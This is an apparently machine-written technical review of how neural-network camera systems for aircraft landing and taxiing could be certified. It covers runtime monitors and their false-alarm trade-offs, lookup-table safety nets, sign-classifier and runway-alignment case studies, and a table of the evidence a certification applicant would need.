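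The camera and the satellite receiver can both depend on the runway database, a link that is easy to overlook. In Florida, a wrong runway size made the camera's distance estimates wrong. Comparing them with the satellite receiver's would have revealed the mistake, because the receiver does not use the runway's width. But if the runway's size and position had both come from the same faulty survey, both sources could have been wrong together.

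Cima and colleagues doubt that a trusted monitor and a simple fallback will spare developers much of the work of assuring the network, as some developers hope. They describe an automated taxiing system with three monitors: one uses satellite and inertial position, one finds the centreline with conventional image processing, and one looks for unfamiliar images. If the monitors detect a problem, the aircraft stops. That works for taxiing, although even a stationary aircraft can be a hazard on a runway. For harder tasks, a monitor able to recognise every unsafe situation may be as complex as the network, in which case the effort would be better spent on the network. Cima and colleagues propose assigning a high assurance level to the network, its filter and its out-of-distribution monitor together, with no reduction for an outside monitor.

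### False alarms and the missed approach

Every monitor also stops some approaches that would have ended well. If guidance ends whenever two channels disagree, a failure of either one ends it. Two channels that each fail in 1 landing in 100,000 therefore lose guidance in 2 landings in 100,000, even though they almost never give wrong guidance together. A third channel and a majority vote would restore continuity, but again only if the failures are independent.

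ICAO limits the probability of a transmitter shutting down in the critical final stages of an approach to 2 × 10⁻⁶. If those stages last 30 seconds, a camera taking ten images a second would take 300. If rejecting any one of them ended guidance, and rejections were independent, the monitor could reject only about 7 fault-free images in a billion and still meet that limit. The corner check's threshold would have to rise to about 38. The monitor would then react only to errors of about six standard deviations or more, compared with less than four at a threshold of 13.8. Heavy tails would make this worse, because six-sigma errors would be much more common than the bell curve predicts.

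Requiring three rejections in a row allows many more false rejections. If rejections are independent, the monitor can reject about 1 fault-free image in 500 and still meet the limit. The delay is about 0.3 seconds, during which an aircraft flying at 70 m/s on a 3° path descends about 1 m. But rejections are seldom independent. Cima and colleagues distinguish isolated errors, which changing a single pixel might correct, from errors in conditions where training data was scarce, which tend to persist from image to image. Unfamiliar snow could trigger the monitor on every image. Dario and colleagues found that the three monitors together rejected nearly a third of all images without cause. At that rate, no counting rule would give usable continuity.

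A missed approach is a safe response as long as the aircraft has height, fuel and somewhere to go. The Air Canada aircraft at San Francisco sank about 30 feet after its crew abandoned the landing, so an alarm at 25 feet would probably come too late to avoid touching the runway. Under EASA's Category III rules, an aircraft should still be able to climb away safely after touching the runway, but in fog the crew would have to touch down and climb away without having seen where they were.

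Climbing away may be more dangerous than landing when the aircraft is on fire, short of fuel or flying on one engine toward high ground. In those cases it would be better to keep imperfect guidance and tell the crew how large the error might be. A protection level provides that information, unlike a monitor that can only accept or reject the guidance.

A second approach helps only if the cause of the first rejection has gone. If 1 approach in 100 ended in a random false alarm, two in a row would happen once in 10,000 attempts. But snow on the runway markings will still be there ten minutes later, and the monitor will reject the second approach too. Other aircraft with the same software will also lose guidance at that airport, and they may all divert to the same alternate at once. Designers should therefore count losses of guidance per weather situation as well as per landing.

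Missed approaches carry some risk. If 1 in 100,000 ended in a catastrophe (an invented figure), a monitor that caused a missed approach once in every 1,000 landings would add 10⁻⁸ to the probability of catastrophe per landing. That could exceed the risk the monitor removes. As Cima and colleagues note, even a perfect monitor guarantees only that failures are detected, and the aircraft still has to land.

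### Safety nets

It would be better if the software could replace a wrong output with the right one. Christensen, Stefani and colleagues (2026), in *On the Applicability of Safety Nets*, do this for aircraft collision avoidance. The original system is a table of the best manoeuvre for every situation, but it needs at least 4 GiB of memory, too much for current avionics. The team trains small networks to imitate simplified versions of the table, then runs the networks on every entry. Wherever a network gives the wrong manoeuvre, they store the right one in a much smaller table, the safety net. In flight, the software rounds the situation to the nearest entry and looks for that entry in the safety net. If the entry is not there, the software uses the network.

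The networks for horizontal manoeuvres were correct on 99.65% of about 2.2 million table entries, and those for vertical manoeuvres on 97.77% of about 36 million. With their safety nets, they occupy 4.76 MiB and 223 MiB respectively. Christensen and colleagues argue that this meets EASA's objective on generalisation bounds without statistics, because the networks and safety nets together make no errors on the entries. However, this proves nothing about situations between the entries. The 41 bearings in the horizontal table, for example, are 9° apart if they are evenly spaced.

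The method does not extend to images. It needs a list of inputs short enough to check one by one, and the correct answer for each. The number of possible 224 × 224 colour images has more than 360,000 digits. Even the taxiing network that used 8 × 16 grey pixels has about 10³⁰⁸ possible inputs. Storing only the photographs on which the network is known to fail would help little, because sensor noise alone prevents any photograph from recurring exactly.

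A table indexed by pose instead of by pixels would be short enough, but one pose corresponds to countless images in different light and weather, and the software would need to know the pose before it could look anything up. A table could still suit a later stage of the system. Once the pose is known, the choice between continuing and climbing away depends on a few numbers, such as height, deviation and protection level. If engineers used a network for that decision, they could check it against a table, though any error in the pose would carry over into the lookup.

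## Certification arguments tried on example systems

An applicant has to combine datasets, test results, proofs and monitors into one argument that the system is safe enough to approve. No accepted argument of this kind for a landing network appears to be public, but researchers have tried such arguments on two related systems. One reads airport signs while the aircraft taxis, and its designers go through the objectives of the existing software standard, DO-178C, one at a time. The other keeps an aircraft on the runway centreline after touchdown, and its designers argue from three general properties of the finished product.

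### A network that reads airport signs

*Toward Design Assurance of Machine-Learning Airborne Systems*, by Dmitriev, Schumann and Holzapfel, describes a hypothetical Runway Sign Classifier. A neural network draws a box around each sign in a forward-facing camera's image and labels the sign as mandatory (red background) or information (yellow background). Standard text-recognition software then reads the lettering.

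The same network could do three jobs, each with its own DAL. If it only reads signs aloud to a pilot who can also see them, DAL D is enough. If it warns the crew about a no-entry sign and then brakes the aircraft, it needs DAL C. If it guides an aircraft that taxis by itself, it needs DAL B or A.

At DAL D, DO-178C sets eleven development and verification objectives, none requiring structural coverage or detailed low-level requirements. To apply them, Dmitriev and colleagues took the unusual step of treating the training images as part of the software's requirements, because those images determine what the network does. Reviewers checked the images against the written requirements. The team met eight objectives through such reviews and through tests on an ordinary computer. It left out the other three, which concern the software architecture and the aircraft's own computer, because a network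 raises no special difficulty there.

The network had to find at least 95% of signs, and it found over 99% in a test set of about 150 images from the FlightGear simulator and 50 frames from cockpit videos. This result is weaker evidence than it looks because the test images helped to shape the network. The network at first did worse on them than on the validation images, so the team studied the failures, corrected the data and repeated the cycle until it passed. The 50 real frames were also too few to establish 95% by themselves. If each frame shows one sign, even a perfect score leaves an upper limit of 5.8% on the share of signs missed, above the 5% allowed.

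### Two networks and a comparison at DAL C

DAL C adds objectives that a network cannot meet directly, such as tracing the detailed design to requirements and measuring which statements the tests execute. Dmitriev, Schumann and colleagues (2023), in *Runway Sign Classifier*, avoid these objectives by adding a second network and a monitor. They argue that this architecture allows DAL D for each network and DAL C for the whole system.

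The first network is the original YOLOv2 detector, built in MATLAB and trained on FlightGear images. The second is Faster R-CNN, a larger detector that first proposes likely regions and then classifies them. A different person built it in Python and trained it on X-Plane images. The requirements also call for the two networks to use different hardware and be verified by different people.

The monitor passes on the first network's output if both networks report the same class of sign and their boxes have an IoU of at least 0.32. Otherwise it marks the output invalid. The team chose 0.32 from the measured spread of agreement, to keep the system available more than 95% of the time. On the curve they fitted to that spread, which has a mean of 0.66, about 2% of pairs fall below the threshold. (The printed standard deviation, 0.54, is impossible for a quantity between 0 and 1. The curve's parameters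 give 0.15.)

The team therefore based the threshold on availability and did not check it against a hazard. Two boxes of equal size have an IoU of 0.32 when they are offset sideways by about half their width. An offset this large may be harmless for a sign, but not for a runway. The team also did not measure how often both networks make the same mistake. The networks are so accurate that a few hundred images contain too few errors to measure this.

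The separate simulators make the networks less alike, but both datasets follow the same list of data requirements, which covers three airports, four kinds of weather, four times of day, and ranges of distance, height and sideways offset. If the list omits a condition, both networks may be unprepared for it. Both would also receive images from the same camera.

### What replaced structural coverage

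Beyond the DAL D objectives, Dmitriev and colleagues analyse 23 that apply at DAL C.

| How the team dealt with the objective | Number | Examples |
|---|---|---|
| Directly, by reviewing and testing | 14 | Requirements are verifiable; the trained network complies with them |
| By testing the trained model instead of the aircraft's code | 4 | Code complies with the design and is robust |
| By pointing to the two networks and the monitor | 5 | Design traces to requirements; tests execute every statement |

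The last count is one too high because of the fifth objective, which concerns how parts of the software exchange data and control each other. The team concluded that this objective needs ordinary methods, but they did not apply them in the study.

Instead of replacing structural coverage with a new measurement, the team argues that if one network has learned something unintended, the other will probably disagree and the monitor will block the output. This argument depends on the two networks making different mistakes.

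The closest thing to a coverage measure is DataTrace, a tool that links images to the written conditions they represent and counts the images for each condition. In one set of 552 images, it found 228 in fair weather, 108 in rain, 96 in fog and 48 in snow. The other 72 apparently have no weather label. DataTrace identifies requirements that no image represents, while structural coverage can expose code that no requirement explains. Neither examines the network's weights. DataTrace also counts each condition separately, so its counts don't show whether the set includes any images of snow at dusk.

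Tracing also works only if the requirements agree with each other. The system must recognise signs up to 75 m away, but the data requirements cover only distances of 10 to 16 m. The network's requirement covers signs 10 to 30 pixels high. If its 128-pixel image spans the 40° that the system must cover, a sign 1 m high is about 2 pixels high at 75 m. The team chose the system-level numbers arbitrarily, for illustration, so the mismatch is not a fault in a real product, but it did pass the reviews that the team counts towards compliance.

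### Could the sign classifier reach DAL A or B?

Dmitriev and colleagues leave the self-taxiing version to future work, which they expect to include robustness analysis and the detection of out-of-distribution inputs. Their present method probably won't work for that version. It works at DAL C because one step down is DAL D, where the objectives that a network cannot meet no longer apply. Those objectives still apply one step below DAL A or B, so at those levels the team would need a substitute for structural coverage or an authority willing to allow a larger reduction.

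The monitor's response to disagreement between the networks, which is to invalidate the output, is also less useful at those levels. Losing the output matters little if a pilot is steering, but it leaves a self-taxiing aircraft without guidance. An availability of 95% would be far too low for landing, given ICAO's limit on losing guidance.

### Three properties instead of a list

In December 2015, the FAA brought specialists together at a workshop to look for a simpler basis for approval. The effort led to the Overarching Properties, three properties that should together be sufficient for approving any product on an aircraft. Holloway (2019), in *Understanding the Overarching Properties*, a NASA document, gives their definitions:

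- **Intent:** the defined intended behaviour is correct and complete with respect to the desired behaviour.
- **Correctness:** the implementation is correct with respect to its defined intended behaviour, under foreseeable operating conditions.
- **Innocuity:** parts of the implementation that the defined intended behaviour does not require have no unacceptable impact.

The desired behaviour is what everyone with authority over the product needs from it, including what the regulations and the safety assessment require. The defined intended behaviour is the record of the desired behaviour, typically a set of requirements. An impact is unacceptable if it compromises the safety assessment. A product needs all three properties, because a product that meets its requirements exactly can still be dangerous if the requirements left something out. Innocuity overlaps heavily with structural coverage,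 since both concern functions that nobody asked for.

The applicant has to show, by any convincing means, that the finished product has the properties, and Holloway warns against reading them as objectives like those of DO-178C. Authorities would still need to know how the developers built the product, because nobody can establish the properties from the product alone.

### A runway alignment system at DAL A

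A team from GE first applied the properties to two small networks that monitor the backup battery of a flight recorder. *Assurance of Machine Learning-Based Aerospace Systems* (Paul, Prince and colleagues, 2023), a report for the FAA, sets out the premises for each property. In their 2026 report, Paul and colleagues revised the argument for the hypothetical runway alignment system. They assumed DAL A because loss of steering or wrong steering could be catastrophic.

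The design has three cameras, one on the nose and one on each wing. Each camera feeds its own perception unit, which consists of an input filter and a neural network. The filter should reject images unlike the training data. The network estimates the aircraft's sideways distance from the centreline and its angle relative to that line. A flight management computer compares the three pairs of estimates and sends commands to the autopilot.

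The team used a public network that takes 8 × 16 greyscale images. Its makers trained it on 179,327 images of one runway in X-Plane and tested it on 26,396 others. All the images come from a camera on the right wing, so they do not cover the other two positions. The table gives the mean squared error over both outputs, so lower is better.

| Light in the test images | Network trained only in that light | Network trained in all four |
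|---|---|---|
| Morning | 2.3 | 3.2 |
| Afternoon | 3.3 | 3.7 |
| Overcast | 1.2 | 2.7 |
| Night | 21.6 | 15.7 |

A network trained only on morning images had an error score of 103 at night, about 45 times its morning score. Training on images from all four lighting conditions removed most of that gap, but the night score was still four to six times as high as the others. If the score adds the squared errors in metres and degrees, the typical night error after this broader training could be as large as 4 m or 4°.

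### Tracing the three arguments

The 2023 report by Paul and colleagues has four premises for Intent. The requirements must cover every need and be verifiable. The development data must be free of malicious images, and the component must properly handle inputs outside its training. The 2026 version adds that the development data must suit the operating conditions, because this data serves as the network's low-level requirements.

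The example requirements in the 2026 report would not satisfy these premises. They require the perception unit to compute the aircraft's angle to the centreline during approach and landing, but not the sideways distance, which the system also needs. They set no limit on the error in either quantity. The images show only an aircraft on the ground, so they do not cover the approach. Paul and colleagues wrote the requirements to illustrate the method, but an assessor would have to reject them in a real application.

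For Correctness, the applicant must show that the developers trained the network on the intended data and that the implementation meets its requirements on separate qualification data that represents the operating conditions. The developers must not see the qualification data, and the people who qualify the network must not use the development data. The example requirements set no error limit, so no test result, even an error of 4 m at night, could show that the network fails them.

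Innocuity is the hardest property to show, because nobody can point to the parts of a network that its requirements do not call for. Paul and colleagues argue indirectly that if the safety assessment identifies every failure condition of the component, and requirements mitigate each one, then no part of the component, required or not, can have an unacceptable impact. In 2023, they called this an ad-hoc solution. In the 2026 version, the equipment that receives the network's output can also provide the mitigation, because a network cannot detect its own mistake on an ordinary image it has not seen before.

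Paul and colleagues also count any network behaviour that could lead to a failure of the larger system as a failure condition, including an ordinary wrong answer. This makes the condition easy to identify, but it covers every possible mistake, so the argument depends mainly on the equipment that must catch them. In the example, the flight management computer announces a failure when all three units disagree for ten consecutive cycles. It would give no warning if all three made the same error, which is likely at night if they use the same network. If a cycle lasts one second, like the interval between the training images, an aircraft rolling at 50 m/s covers 500 m before the warning. A steering error of 1° would move it about 9 m sideways over that distance.

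### What the argument leaves to be shown

Paul and colleagues assume that engineers will separately verify the software that prepares the images and the flight management computer that receives the results. Verifying the image software is important because cropping and shrinking change an image drastically, and test results hold only if the aircraft processes images exactly as the developers did. The Innocuity argument depends only on suitable requirements existing for the flight management computer, and someone else must show that the computer meets them. The applicant also has to decide how much evidence each premise needs at the given DAL.

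The team gives no evidence for most of the premises and lists obstacles to producing it. Nobody has settled how to define an abnormal image so that a filter can reject it, how to test whether a dataset is representative, or how to detect a network's failures during operation. There is also no agreed way to estimate a network's failure probability as engineers do for an ordinary sensor, which is a large gap for a DAL A function.

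The argument also depends on the foreseeable operating conditions, which Holloway defines as all known normal and abnormal conditions in which the system is used. He warns against both dismissing a condition because it seems improbable and requiring developers to consider everything anyone can imagine. He thinks history suggests that leaving out too much is the greater danger. Paul and colleagues leave the choice to the customer, engineers and regulators, who must agree on the conditions in enough detail to set data requirements and error limits.

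This differs from an ODD, which developers can narrow until the network works. Partly snow-covered markings are rare but well known, so on Holloway's definition they are foreseeable wherever aircraft land in winter. An applicant could exclude them from the ODD, but would then have to show how the crew or the equipment prevents the system's use in snow. The definition provides no protection against conditions that nobody knows about. Paul and colleagues accept that there may always be a normal image for which a network gives the wrong answer, so they rely on the equipment downstream.

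### Objectives or properties

With a list of objectives, an applicant knows in advance which reviews, tests and records to produce, and an authority can compare one project with another. However, the existing list was written for programmed software, and a team can complete it without connecting the results to safety. Dmitriev and colleagues kept the same functional requirements when they moved from DAL D to DAL C, so a network that may miss 1 sign in 20 met the accuracy requirement at both levels, even though a miss had more serious consequences at DAL C. They also found no counterpart in EASA's 2023 guidance to some of the troublesome objectives, including structural coverage, so following that guidance would drop those objectives without resolving the problem they raise.

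Arguing for properties requires the applicant to connect the network's behaviour to the aircraft's hazards, and it works for technology that no standard anticipated. Its weakness is that nobody has defined how much evidence is enough. One assessor might accept images in four kinds of light as representative of operation, while another might also require images taken in snow. *White Paper Machine Learning in Certified Systems* (2021) argues that the properties are too abstract to serve as a complete means of compliance until someone refines them. Holloway himself treats their sufficiency as an assumption that nobody has conclusively demonstrated. European case studies also found deficiencies in both early approaches, under trial in 2018, to writing criteria for judging whether a product has the properties.

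Both examples rely on comparing the outputs of several networks and no longer trusting them when they disagree, but neither team measured how often the networks would be wrong at the same time. Either method should also have exposed the gaps in the example requirements, since both include checking that the requirements are right and verifiable, but the result depends heavily on how strictly someone does that check.

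The methods are compatible. Paul and colleagues would use the properties for the network and existing standards for the rest of the system. Neither example includes an estimated failure probability. To estimate one, an applicant could try the statistical verifier that Durand and colleagues applied to a runway detector.

### An evidence package for vision-based landing

The second column of the table lists the documents that call for each claim. The other columns are inferences about what an applicant would offer and where that offering would be weakest, since neither authority has published an example package for a landing network.

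| Claim | Who asks for it | Evidence offered | Assumption it rests on | Present weakness |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The operating conditions are fully described | EASA (ODD); Correctness property | Ranges for position, light, weather and runway surface, plus a hazard list | Someone thought of every important condition | The main public datasets with a written ODD cover only clear daylight |
| The requirements capture what a safe landing needs | Intent property; DO-178C | Limits on position error and undetected wrong guidance, derived from the safety assessment | Errors in the image translate predictably into errors in flight | Neither example system derives its accuracy requirement from a hazard |
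| The data covers the conditions | EASA; the FAA's data completeness | Images traced to conditions and combinations of conditions | The labels describe what affects the network | Counts for single conditions hide missing combinations |
| The network works on landings it has not seen | EASA; Correctness property | One final test, with results by airport and condition | The test landings resemble operation | A rate of 10⁻⁵ takes about 300,000 clean landings |
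| Small disturbances do not change the output much | EASA (robustness); the FAA's sensitivity | Proofs for noise and brightness | The mathematical set matches real disturbances | Proofs cover very slight noise, and no realistic fog or glare |
| The risk is acceptable in each recognisable rare condition | ICAO's limits for any one landing | Simulated approaches, checked against paired real flights | The network makes the same errors in both | No published search for failures includes the paired check |
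| The system catches wrong guidance in time | Innocuity property; ICAO's integrity limits | Tests of the monitor, plus an independent position source | The two sources rarely fail together | In one test, three monitors together missed about half of the network's errors |
| The installed network matches the tested one | EASA; DO-178C | The same images run through both versions | Image preparation is identical | Neither example was tested on flight hardware |
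| The evidence stays valid in service | EASA (recording in operation) | Records from ordinary landings, with a reference position | The records include difficult landings | Crews avoid the worst weather |
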